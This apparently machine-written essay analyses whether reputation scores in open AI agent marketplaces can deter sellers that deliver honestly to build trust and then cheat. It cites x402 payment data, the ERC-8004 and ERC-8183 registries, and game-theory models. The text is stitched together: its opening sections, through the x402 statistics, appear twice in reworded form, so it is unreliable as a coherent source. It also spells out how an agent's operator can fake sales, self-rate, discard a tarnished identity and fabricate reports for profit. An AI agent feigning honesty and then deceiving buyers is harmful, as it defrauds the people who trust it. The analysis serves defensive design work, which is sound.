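# Can reputation systems in open agent marketplaces resist bots that cooperate first and defect later?

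## Agent marketplaces and the job of a reputation score

In an agent marketplace, software programs called *agents* buy services from one another, such as market data sold by the query, document translation, or checks on whether a crypto wallet looks safe to deal with. Each agent makes its own trading decisions on behalf of its *operator*, the person or firm that controls it and keeps its profits. In an *open* marketplace, anyone's agent can join without proof of who its operator is. A buyer's main evidence about a seller there is often its *reputation score*, a number or record computed from past transactions and shown to possible trading partners.

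A reputation score describes an agent's past conduct, so an operator who understands how buyers use the score can have the agent behave well only as long as that is useful, and then cheat.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a furniture importer runs a purchasing agent that needs a background report on a new supplier, with a company-register extract, a sanctions check and any recent lawsuits. The agent searches a public directory, finds a dozen agents that sell such reports, and reads their scores. It chooses one called Tern, which has forty good ratings and charges $10. Tern's server answers the request with a machine-readable notice giving the amount due and the payment address. The importer's agent signs a payment authorisation, an intermediary carries out the transfer, and Tern sends the report. The importer may later leave a rating.

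The buyer pays before it sees the report, and seeing it doesn't help much. An honest report costs Tern $4 in register fees and computing, but a language model can invent one with the same headings and a plausible company number for almost nothing. The importer may not find out until a shipment fails to arrive. The buyer's software can verify the price, the address and the transfer, but when it pays, it can't verify that Tern did the work, so it has to trust the seller.

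### Why a stranger would deliver

Suppose the report is worth $16 to the importer. An agent *cooperates* when it delivers what was agreed. A seller *defects* by taking the payment and delivering less or nothing, and a buyer defects by taking the report without paying. The table shows each side's gain in dollars, with the buyer's first, assuming that an invented report costs nothing to produce and is worth nothing to the buyer.

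| | Seller delivers | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 6, 6 | −10, 10 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 16, −4 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get nothing, while honest trade would earn each of them $6. If the buyer pays in advance, it can no longer defect. Only the top row then applies, and Tern can earn $6 by trading honestly or $10 by defecting. A buyer that expects Tern to defect won't pay, so a trade that would have helped both never happens.

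Repetition can change the sum. Say the importer wants one report a month, neither side knows which purchase will be the last, and the importer will never return to Tern after a bogus report. What Tern then stands to lose depends on its *discount factor*, written β: how much it values income one period later, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Steady honesty is worth

6 + 6β + 6β² + … = 6 / (1 − β),

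while cheating brings $10 once. Honesty is at least as good when 6 / (1 − β) ≥ 10, which means β ≥ 0.4. At β = 0.9 the honest income is worth $60, and the $10 looks like a poor bargain.

β reflects both a preference for money sooner and the chance that there is no next period. An agent that makes a sale every few minutes has almost no reason to discount the next sale for the delay, so for software the chance of having no next period probably matters more. A β as low as 0.4 per sale would mean that the operator expects only about a 40% chance of selling again.

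Most buyers in an open marketplace will not come back every month, and many will buy from a given seller only once. A public record substitutes for repeat purchases. Buyers who have never met Tern can refuse it over what it did to the importer, so Tern is in a repeated game with the whole market. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation as capital, a stock that brings in future business. They split it into level (how good the ratings are) and maturity (how much evidence supports them), since a perfect score over three sales should attract less work than the same score over three thousand.

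The public record can do this job only if ratings reflect real dealings, later buyers act on them, and a bad record stays with the operator who profited from the cheating. Current systems fall short on the first and last conditions.

### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 record

Payment came first, with *x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025), a protocol that Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, published in May 2025. It revives "402 Payment Required", a long-unused web status code. The seller's server returns the code with the payment terms, and the buyer's agent signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) and pays the ledger's fee. A body with 40 members now looks after the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation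 (2026).

The ledger records the payer's address, the recipient's address and the amount, but not whether the seller delivered or who controls the two addresses. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, one of the main blockchains for agent payments. They then traced which addresses shared a source of funds. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or circled inside a closed group. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked cluster. The 64% figure doesn't prove fakery, because a company that holds wallets for many customers can leave the same trace. Trade between independent parties was worth somewhere between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

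The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, and the facilitators paid them. So a seller can fake a long sales history almost for free, and a reputation score that counted payments would rise as a result.

In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) later counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days before 3 August 2026, with a mean of 5.5 cents, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They interpret this as an active market in small services, but they did not separate out payments inside a single cluster, so I put little weight on that interpretation.

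## Agent marketplaces and the job of a reputation score

An agent marketplace is a market where software programs buy services from one another. An *agent* is a program that makes its own trading decisions on behalf of an owner, and its *operator* is the person or firm that controls it and keeps its profits. Some agents sell market data by the query, while others translate documents or check whether a crypto wallet looks safe to deal with. In an *open* marketplace, anyone can add an agent without proving who operates it. A buyer's main evidence about a seller there is often the seller's *reputation score*, a number or record computed from past transactions and shown to possible trading partners.

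A reputation score describes past conduct, so an operator who understands how buyers use it can have an agent behave well for as long as that is useful and then cheat.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a furniture importer's purchasing agent needs a background report on a new supplier, with a company-register extract, a sanctions check and any recent lawsuits. It searches a public directory, finds a dozen agents that sell such reports, and reads their scores. It chooses an agent called Tern, which has forty good ratings and charges $10. Tern's server replies with a machine-readable payment request that gives the amount and the payment address. The buyer's agent signs a payment authorisation, an intermediary transfers the money, and Tern sends the report. The buyer may leave a rating later.

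The buyer pays before it sees the report, and seeing it doesn't help much. An honest report costs Tern $4 in register fees and computing. A language model can invent one with the same headings and a plausible company number for almost nothing, and the importer may not find out until a shipment fails to arrive. The buyer's software can verify the price, the address and the transfer, but it has to trust that Tern did the work, because it can't verify this at the time of purchase.

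### Why a stranger would deliver

Suppose the report is worth $16 to the importer. A seller *cooperates* by delivering as agreed and *defects* by taking the payment and delivering less or nothing. A buyer defects by taking the report without paying. The table shows each side's gain in dollars, with the buyer's first, and assumes that an invented report costs the seller nothing to produce and is worth nothing to the buyer.

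| | Seller delivers | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 6, 6 | −10, 10 |
| Buyer does not pay | 16, −4 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect they get nothing, while honest trade would have earned each of them $6. If the buyer pays in advance, it can no longer defect, so only the top row remains, and Tern chooses between $6 for trading honestly and $10 for defecting. A buyer who expects Tern to take the $10 keeps its money, and a trade that would have helped both never happens.

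Repetition can change the sum. Say the importer wants one report a month, neither side knows which purchase will be the last, and the importer will never return to Tern after a bogus report. What Tern then stands to lose depends on its *discount factor*, written β: how much it values income one period later, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Steady honesty is worth

6 + 6β + 6β² + … = 6 / (1 − β),

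while cheating brings $10 once. Honesty is at least as good when 6 / (1 − β) ≥ 10, which means β ≥ 0.4. At β = 0.9 the honest income is worth $60, and the $10 looks like a poor bargain.

β reflects both a preference for earlier money and the chance that there is no next period. When an agent makes a sale every few minutes, the wait has almost no effect on how much it values the next sale, so the chance of having no next period probably matters more for software. A β as low as 0.4 per sale would mean that the operator sees only about a 40% chance of selling again.

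Many buyers in an open marketplace will deal with a given seller only once. A public record makes up for this by letting buyers who have never dealt with Tern refuse it because of what it did to the importer. Tern is then in a repeated game with the whole market. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that brings in future business. It splits reputation into level (how good the ratings are) and maturity (how much evidence supports them), since a perfect score over three sales should attract less work than the same score over three thousand.

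All this assumes that ratings reflect real transactions, that later buyers act on them, and that a bad record stays with the operator who profited. Current systems do little to prevent fake ratings or to stop operators from escaping a bad record.

### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 record

Payment came first, with *x402*, a protocol that the US crypto exchange Coinbase published in May 2025 (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025). It revives "402 Payment Required", a long-unused web status code. The seller's server returns the code with its terms, and the buyer's agent signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) and pays the ledger's fee. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), a foundation with 40 members now looks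 after the protocol.

The ledger shows the payer's address, the recipient's address and the amount, but not whether the seller delivered or who controls the two addresses. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that agents use, between September 2025 and June 2026, together worth $44.1 million. They also traced which addresses shared a source of funds. In 21% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or circled inside a closed group. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster of linked addresses. The payments in this second group aren't necessarily fake, because a company that holds wallets for many customers can leave the same trace. Trade between independent parties was worth somewhere between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

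The facilitators paid a total of about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments. A seller can therefore manufacture a long sales history almost for free, and this would raise its reputation score if the score counted payments.

In a later count, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days before 3 August 2026. The payments averaged 5.5 cents and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They interpret this as an active market in small services, but that interpretation is shaky because they did not separate out payments inside a single cluster.

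*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) followed in August 2025 with a proposed standard for agent identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks. It has three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is for recording independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the job, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working deployment of this registry by May 2026.

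ERC-8004 sets no rule for turning feedback into a score. De Rossi and colleagues expected other services to do that. The deployed contract, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, accepts a number of almost any size with two free-text labels, and returns the plain average over whichever reviewers and labels the reader selects. Two buyers can therefore correctly compute quite different scores for the same seller. Reviewers also don't all use the same scale. Under the label "review", some clients on Ethereum appear to rate out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 and a very good 90 average to 47.5. A single extreme rating can also distort a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

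A reviewer also doesn't have to be a customer. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, limited scores to 0–100 and required the seller's signed permission for each reviewer, but the deployed contract has neither rule. It blocks only the agent's registered owner and the addresses that the owner has authorised. Anyone else can rate the agent, and so can the owner by using a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the feedback on each of three blockchains included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

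The other gap is that an ERC-8004 identity belongs to a ledger address, which the registry does not connect to a known person or firm. One operator can therefore secretly hold many identities (Sybil identities), or drop one with a bad record and start again (whitewashing). The identity is also a transferable token, and feedback attaches to the token's number, so whoever buys the token gets its reputation.

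Registration figures are a poor measure of how many agents trade. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 identities on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. The share with a valid description that listed at least one service was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 networks by 3 August. The two totals cannot be used to calculate growth, because the August count for Base is lower than the May count, which suggests that the teams counted differently.

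In February 2026, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposed a standard escrow contract for jobs. The client locks the payment in the contract, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start either releases the money to the provider or returns it to the client. If nobody decides by the deadline, the client can get a refund. The contract records the parties, the price and the outcome, but it has no reputation system and no way to dispute a decision. *ERC-8183* recommends recording each outcome in ERC-8004 as feedback, which would at least tie those ratings to funded jobs.

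How much this would help Tern's customers depends on the evaluator. An evaluator who can't tell an invented supplier report from a real one will release the money for either. The standard also lets the client act as evaluator, in which case the provider has to trust the client not to reject the work and keep it. An operator that acts as client, provider and evaluator at once gets its money back, less any fees, and gains a record of completed work.

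Commercial platforms now combine these functions. The crypto exchange OKX launched a marketplace on 30 June 2026 where agents hire and pay one another, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents* reports that the launch followed a closed beta with 50 service providers and that agents build reputations they can carry elsewhere. OKX applies its exchange's fraud detection, a partner firm supplies dispute resolution, and users don't need an OKX account. The Paypers gives neither a reputation formula nor a count of trades, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard the reputation would be to game.

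### A bot that turns, and what it means to resist it

Now suppose Tern's operator never meant to stay honest. For ten weeks Tern sells four genuine reports a week and makes a weekly profit of $24. With forty good ratings, it attracts ten buyers a week and its weekly profit rises to $60. Then a large buyer, reassured by the score, orders a hundred reports and pays $1,000 in advance. Honest work would cost Tern $400 and leave a profit of $600. Tern instead sends a hundred fabricated reports and keeps the full $1,000, which is $400 more than it would have made honestly. This is the *cooperate-then-defect strategy*, in which an agent deals honestly to earn trust and cheats once that trust is worth enough.

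When the bad ratings arrive, the operator abandons the name. A new identity costs a few cents in ledger fees. If it finds four buyers a week, as Tern once did, the operator earns $24 a week instead of $60 for ten weeks, giving up $360. After that, the new name earns as much as the old one did. Even if the operator values the income from those weeks fully (β = 1), it ends up about $40 ahead by cheating. A lower β would increase the gain.

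A reputation system *resists* the strategy if the strategy earns its operator less than steady honesty would, at a cost that honest newcomers can bear. The market in the example fails because the strategy earns $40 more than honesty. If buyers there held back until a seller had eighty good ratings, starting again after cheating would take twenty weeks and cost $720 in lost income, so honesty would earn comfortably more. But every honest newcomer would also spend ten more weeks at the lower income, giving up $360, and some would not bother to enter. A market could pass the test even if an operator occasionally cheated at a loss, but it would fail if it kept out every cheat by admitting no newcomers.

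## When defection pays more than a good reputation

Tern's operator came out about $40 ahead by cheating because an unusually large order arrived and a new name cost little. Economists studied the general form of this calculation decades before software sellers existed. An operator compares what it can gain by cheating now with the future income it would lose, and a reputation keeps it honest only if the lost income is larger.

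### The premium that honest sellers must earn

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller would keep its promises if no court enforced them. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but they tell one another everything afterwards, so a seller who cheats one buyer loses all of them in the next period.

Even a threat that severe doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production. An honest seller then earns nothing on its future sales, so it has nothing to lose and does better by cheating once. To keep sellers honest, the price must stay far enough above cost that the present value of the margin on all future sales exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this margin to "protection money" that buyers pay. They quote Adam Smith, who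 noted in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than workmen of equal skill because customers trusted them with precious metals.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the margin has to be. Let p be the price, c the cost of an honest unit, c₀ the cost of a worthless one, and r the interest rate per period, so that β = 1/(1 + r). A seller who sells one unit per period earns (p − c)(1 + r)/r by staying honest forever, and p − c₀ by cheating once and leaving. Honesty pays at least as well when

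p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

For Tern, with c = $4 and c₀ = 0, the lowest honest price is 4(1 + r), or 4/β. At β = 0.9 that is $4.44, a premium of 44 cents over cost. At β = 0.4 it is $10, which is why Tern's actual price of $10 was just high enough at that β in the earlier example of monthly sales.

In Shapiro's model, newcomers don't compete away the premium that honest sellers earn, because a newcomer has to sell its first unit at the price of a worthless one. At any higher price, a cheat could enter, sell one bad unit and leave with a profit. A newcomer to Tern's trade would therefore give its first report away, lose $4, and recover exactly that much from later premiums of 44 cents. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the premium therefore both deters sellers from cutting quality and repays what they spent on building a reputation.

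This gives buyers a reason to distrust low prices. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers who know the sellers' costs refuse any offer below the price that sustains honesty, since a seller charging so little must be planning to cheat. A purchasing agent that picks the cheapest seller with an acceptable score would accept such an offer.

Their result depends on two conditions that an open marketplace may not meet. The first is that a cheat can't return to the same industry under a new name, which Klein and Leffler rule out in a footnote. The second is a limit on how far a seller can expand while cheating. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a high enough premium still deters cheating as long as cheating doesn't raise output by more than twenty times the honest level. Klein and Leffler thought this second condition was easy to meet because extra production soon becomes expensive. But a language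 model can fabricate the thousandth report about as cheaply as the tenth, so the main limit on the fraud is the number of orders, and a good reputation brings in more orders.

### A model in which reputation brings business

Gatta and colleagues build their model around this link between reputation and orders. The value of the business that customers entrust to a seller in one period, v(F, M), depends on the level of the seller's reputation, F, and its depth, M, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A seller with a high level but no record gets no business, and neither does one with a long record of bad ratings. Improving either F or M makes the other more valuable. In their numerical work, v is the square root of F × M, so a seller with a level of 0.81 and a depth of 0.25 gets 0.45 of the business that a perfect seller would get.

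In each period the agent either stays honest or defects. If it stays honest, it earns a fee f on each unit of business and chooses how much quality q to supply, at a cost c(q). Its score then moves towards the rating that this quality deserves, s(q):

F′ = (1 − λ)F + λs(q).

The number λ sets how quickly the score reacts. The depth M moves in a similar way, at a speed ρ, towards a level that reflects current activity. If the agent defects, it takes a share θ of the business in its hands, pays the re-entry cost κ, and starts again with almost no reputation. (Gatta and colleagues also study an agent that keeps its damaged name and part of its record, which makes defection more attractive.)

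| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Fee earned on each unit of business by an honest agent | 0.06 |
| θ | Share of the business that a defecting agent can take | 0.7 |
| κ | Re-entry cost | 0.05 |
| v₀ | Business volume after a restart | 0.01 |

Amounts are measured relative to the business that a perfect reputation attracts in one period. If that is $1,000 a week, a seller with a perfect reputation can earn $60 a week in fees or take $700 once. Starting again costs $50, and a restarted seller handles $10 of business a week. Numbers like these fit an agent that holds its clients' money and charges a small commission, such as one that books freight for them.

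Let V(F, M) be the most that an agent in a given position can earn from now on, with income one period later multiplied by β. Let V₀ be that value for a restarted agent. The agent's problem can then be written as a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position by the best choice available now and the value of the position that follows:

V(F, M) = the larger of
- θv(F, M) − κ + βV₀ (defect)
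- fv(F, M) + the maximum over q of [βV(F′, M′) − c(q)] (stay honest)

Because V appears on both sides, Gatta and colleagues solve the equation iteratively. They start with a guess of zero everywhere, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and stop when the values change by less than one part in a trillion. They prove that there is exactly one solution and that V never falls when F or M rises, which is what it means here for reputation to be capital. The defection branch contains V₀, so an agent that cheats can rebuild its reputation and cheat again.

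### Why a better reputation can be more tempting to spend

Gatta and colleagues define *temptation* as the value of defecting minus the value of staying honest. A better reputation raises both values, because it brings more business, and so more fees in every future period, but also puts more of other people's money within the seller's reach today. So it isn't obvious that a seller with more to lose is safer to deal with.

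The balance is easiest to see when λ and ρ are close to zero, so that a reputation hardly changes from one period to the next. An agent that stays honest then earns about fv each period. Summed the same way as Tern's monthly sales, these earnings are worth fv / (1 − β).

An agent that defects now gets θv − κ + βV₀. Temptation is the difference:

[θ − f/(1 − β)]v − κ + βV₀.

Neither κ nor V₀ depends on the reputation that the agent has today, so the bracket decides the direction. Temptation grows with reputation when the bracket is positive, that is, when

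θ(1 − β) > f.

An extra dollar of weekly business earns a cheat θ once and an honest agent f every week. If the one-time gain is worth more than the whole stream of fees, each improvement in reputation makes defection more attractive relative to honesty. This condition alone doesn't determine whether defection pays at a given volume, which also depends on κ and V₀.

Tern keeps the whole price when it cheats, so θ = 1, and its honest margin is $6 on $10, so f = 0.6. Its temptation therefore grows with reputation only if β is below 0.4. An agent that keeps just 6% of the money it handles when honest (f = 0.06) is much easier to tempt. With θ = 0.7, its temptation grows with reputation for any β below about 0.914.

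Gatta and colleagues can prove less when reputations move faster. Temptation still rises with reputation if the extra takings are larger than an upper bound on the extra future income. But the bound is loose, so temptation can rise even when the extra takings don't exceed it.

### The baseline in dollars

This example uses the baseline values, with a seller's business limited to $1,000 a week, and sets β = 0.90 per week. Staying honest at a weekly volume v is worth 0.06v/0.10, or 0.6v.

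The value of defection depends on what the agent does after it restarts. A restarted agent handles $10 a week, so it stays honest, because cheating again would bring in $7 and cost $50. Its fees of 60 cents a week are worth $6 in total, or $5.40 at the time of defection because they begin a week later. Defection is therefore worth 0.7v − 50 + 5.40 = 0.7v − 44.60, which equals the value of staying honest at v = $446.

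A seller with $300 of weekly business can earn $180 by staying honest or about $165 by defecting, so it stays honest. At $800, it can earn $480 by staying honest or $515 by defecting, so it defects. An agent that does whatever pays best at its current volume will therefore cooperate first and defect once its volume passes about 45% of the maximum, even without planning to.

At β = 0.95 the honest stream is worth 1.2v and defection is worth 0.7v − 38.60. Honesty is better at every volume.

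These thresholds are calculated from the formula of Gatta and colleagues, who don't report any themselves. Their numerical results roughly support the first one. They solved the full equation at β = 0.90 and mapped where defection pays. With λ = ρ = 0.001 and no stake, the temptation to defect rose with reputation, and the map contained both honest and cheating regions. The formula's boundary almost matched the computed one at those values, but the match worsened as they raised λ and ρ to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. They don't map the baseline for β = 0.95 and report only that a higher β generally shrinks the cheating region.

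The threshold is very sensitive to β. By the same arithmetic it is 0.12 of the maximum at β = 0.80, 0.16 at 0.85 and 0.45 at 0.90, and by 0.91 it has gone beyond the largest volume a seller can have. The re-entry cost matters as much:

| | Re-entry cost 0.05 | Re-entry cost zero |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.90** | Honest below 0.45, cheats above | Cheats at every volume |
| **β = 0.95** | Honest at every volume | Cheats below 0.27, honest above |

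The bottom right cell reverses the pattern. With free re-entry and a patient operator, small sellers cheat repeatedly under new names, while established sellers don't because they have too much to lose. Since a new identity costs only cents, the right-hand column may be closer to current agent marketplaces. Gatta and colleagues include the wider burden of rebuilding a business in κ, which could justify a larger κ, but the low restart volume already accounts for some of that burden.

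The formula also holds reputations fixed, which overstates the advantage of honesty. A seller that restarts after defecting never rebuilds its reputation, so it loses nearly all its future business. Suppose instead that a seller at the maximum volume could return to that volume after n weeks, with no income in between. At β = 0.95, defecting once would then be worth 650 + 0.95ⁿ × 1,200 dollars, against $1,200 for honesty, so defection would pay more if recovery took fifteen weeks or less.

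Frozen scores also mean that ratings don't respond to quality, so an "honest" agent does best by supplying none, and the formula counts its whole fee as profit. When ratings do respond, a perfect score requires full quality, which in the baseline costs $125 a week against at most $60 in fees. The most an agent can sustain at any constant score, even with the deepest possible record, is about $35 a week, at a score near 0.45. At β = 0.95 that is worth about $700, far less than the $1,200 in the formula. So "honest at every volume" holds for reputations that barely move, and I wouldn't rely on it for a marketplace where an agent can build a reputation in ten good weeks.

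### Testing the other assumptions

In the model, every defection leads to a restart, as if all buyers learned of it at once. Current agent registries give little reason to assume this. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) confirms that the registry for independent checks is still almost unused. Exposure therefore depends largely on clients who notice the fraud and report it.

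Shapiro calculated how much the premium must rise when buyers discover fraud less often or later. If they discover only one fraud in five, the premium must be five times as large, so Tern's rises from 44 cents to $2.22. If they discover every fraud, but only after n sales, the lowest honest price rises from 4/β to 4/βⁿ. At β = 0.9 per sale, Tern's price of $10 keeps it honest only if buyers learn of a fraud within eight sales.

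Faster trade makes honesty more attractive to software sellers only if detection speeds up too. Gatta and colleagues note that β moves closer to 1 as customers arrive more often, but a faster seller also completes more sales before buyers learn the truth. If discovery takes a month, βⁿ is the value today of a dollar next month, however many sales fit into that month.

The baseline is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose an agent at the maximum volume can cheat every week, and each fraud has the same chance of forcing a restart. At β = 0.95, where honesty previously paid more at every volume, cheating pays more if that chance is below about 54%.

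Gatta and colleagues replace individual ratings with their average effect, so an honest seller in their model never suffers from a mistaken review. In Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002), buyers see only a noisy sign of the seller's effort, and even a good seller sometimes disappoints them. Good sellers work hard because disappointed buyers may leave, but these departures also drive some good sellers out of the market.

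Bad luck of this kind lowers the value of an honest record, because the owner may lose it anyway. Suppose an honest seller in the baseline has a 5% chance each week of undeservedly falling to the restart volume, but keeps its old name and so has no re-entry cost. At β = 0.95, the honest stream falls from 1.2v to about 0.62v, and cheating pays above roughly 0.53 of the maximum volume. A harsh scoring rule that often punishes honest sellers can therefore weaken their incentive to stay honest.

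The function v(F, M) describes one agent facing passive buyers, who send more business to an agent with a better reputation whatever its incentives. Klein and Leffler's buyers would work out that a seller with β = 0.90 starts defecting at 0.45 and would keep their orders below that point. This would keep the seller honest, but buyers would trade less with the sellers that have the best records. Real buyers act separately, though, and usually can't see how much others have just entrusted to the same agent.

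The model also makes volume vary too smoothly with reputation to capture Tern's fraud, in which the gain from cheating depended on a single large order and the income at risk on ordinary weeks of trade.

An operator may also control several agents and defect with only one, or sell an agent's name, since the identities that Xiong and colleagues studied are transferable tokens. A sale lets an operator who is leaving the market profit from a good reputation without cheating anyone, which is a reason to keep that reputation good until then. But the highest bidder may plan to use the name to cheat.

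The model fixes the fee at 6% and has no competing sellers to undercut it. By the formula, the lowest fee that keeps a seller honest at maximum volume is about 3.3% at β = 0.95 and 6.6% at β = 0.90. This is a form of the quality premium, which competition tends to erode. If rivals push the fee from 6% to 3%, even the more patient seller starts to cheat at maximum volume. Klein and Leffler argued that buyers would refuse prices too low to keep sellers honest, and that rivals would compete by other means, such as signs and shop fittings that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that other software finds in a directory and compares by price and score.

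Competition doesn't reliably drive out cheating sellers. *Competition, Reputation and Cheating* (Vanin, 2009) analyses a market with free entry in which sellers can use introductory prices to signal quality. Cheating firms may still enter, fool even rational buyers, and leave when discovered. Markets with closer substitutes tend to start with lower average quality and less trusting buyers.

The agent in the model knows θ, f, κ, β and exactly how buyers will respond to its score. A real operator has to estimate all of these, and near β = 0.90 an error of 0.01 in β can move it from cheating above 0.45 to never cheating. A platform trying to set a safe limit on business volume has the same difficulty, and it knows less about the operator than the operator does.

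The operator's most useful private knowledge may be when it intends to stop. Klein and Leffler show that no premium can deter cheating if both sides know which sale will be the last. Buyers won't pay for quality on that sale because they expect the seller to cheat. The same reasoning then applies to the sale before it, and so on back to the first. If buyers know only that every seller stops some day, a premium can still work, and they accept that a few of their purchases will be from a seller on its last day. An operator that has already decided to retire an agent next week has a β near zero, whatever the agent's record, and the reputation score doesn't reveal the decision.

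## How long feigned honesty can last

Two agents with the same record can have operators with different intentions. A *committed* seller always delivers, even when cheating would be more profitable, while a *strategic* seller delivers only as long as doing so is more profitable. Buyers have to guess a seller's type from its ratings. In economic models of reputation, a seller's reputation is the probability that buyers assign to its being committed, and a strategic seller profits from keeping that probability high.

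### When everyone knows the last round

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players who meet for a fixed number of rounds and remember every earlier move. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and mutual defection earns each 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns *b*, which is less than 0.

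Klein and Leffler's argument about a known last sale applies here too. Both players are sure to defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same logic rules out cooperation in every earlier round. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, holds equally for a game of two rounds and a game of a thousand.

People in experiments don't play like this. They often cooperate for a long time and earn more than the theory predicts. To explain this while still assuming that players are rational and selfish, Kreps and colleagues supposed that one player thinks there is a small probability q, perhaps 1%, that the other can only play *tit-for-tat*. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

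A rational player can now gain by passing as the tit-for-tat player. If it defects after its opponent has cooperated, it gives itself away, and from then on both sides defect. With n rounds left, giving itself away therefore earns at most a. If it cooperates, it earns at least b in this round and at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a in the remaining ones. Cooperation is better whenever

n > (2a − 4b)/q + 2.

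With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.01, the right-hand side is 702. The rational player therefore imitates tit-for-tat at least until 702 rounds remain, whether the game began with a thousand rounds or a million. Kreps and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game.

Their bounds are loose, as they point out. When tit-for-tat is certain (q = 1), the corresponding bound for both players allows defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the final round.

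### The same argument with Tern's prices

A marketplace sale is simpler, because the buyer pays first and only the seller can then defect, which makes an exact calculation possible. Suppose Tern sells a known number of reports, each to a different buyer, and every buyer sees the outcome of every earlier sale. A buyer gains $6 from a genuine report and loses $10 on a fabricated one, so it pays only if the chance of getting a genuine report is at least 10/16, or 62.5%. Tern makes $6 by delivering a genuine report and $10 by cheating, and it values future income as much as present income.

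A strategic Tern cheats on the last sale, so the last buyer pays only if it is at least 62.5% sure that Tern is committed.

On the second-to-last sale, let p be the probability that Tern is committed, and let x be the chance that a strategic Tern delivers. By Bayes' rule, a delivered report changes the buyers' belief to

p / (p + (1 − p)x).

If p is below 62.5%, a strategic Tern has to randomise. If it always delivered (x = 1), buyers would learn nothing from a delivery, so the last buyer would refuse and Tern would have done better to take its $10 at once. If it never delivered (x = 0), a delivery would prove commitment and the last buyer would pay, so Tern could earn $6 and then $10 by delivering, instead of just $10. Tern therefore delivers just often enough that a delivery raises the belief to exactly 62.5%. The last buyer is then indifferent and pays with probability 0.4, which makes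 Tern indifferent between delivering and taking the $10 at once, since 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10.

The second-to-last buyer knows all this. For that buyer, the overall chance of delivery is p/0.625, which reaches 62.5% when p is about 39%. Each further step back multiplies the required belief by 0.625 again:

| Sales left, including this one | Lowest belief at which a buyer pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
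| 2 | 39.1% |
| 3 | 24.4% |
| 4 | 15.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

Suppose buyers initially see a 10% chance that Tern is committed. A strategic Tern delivers every report until five sales are left. It then delivers with probability 0.617, and a delivery raises buyers' belief that it is committed to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.617), or 15.3%. Each later delivery multiplies that belief by 1.6, to 24.4%, 39.1% and finally 62.5%. If a buyer refuses, trade stops, because buyers learn nothing from a sale that didn't happen and the next buyer needs a stronger belief to buy. If buyers start at 1% instead of 10%, the risky stretch grows only from five sales to ten.

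So even a little doubt has a large effect, and the honest period can be as long as the operator likes. This timing is a problem for a reputation score because, if Tern survives to the last sale, its reputation is at its highest just when a strategic Tern is certain to cheat.

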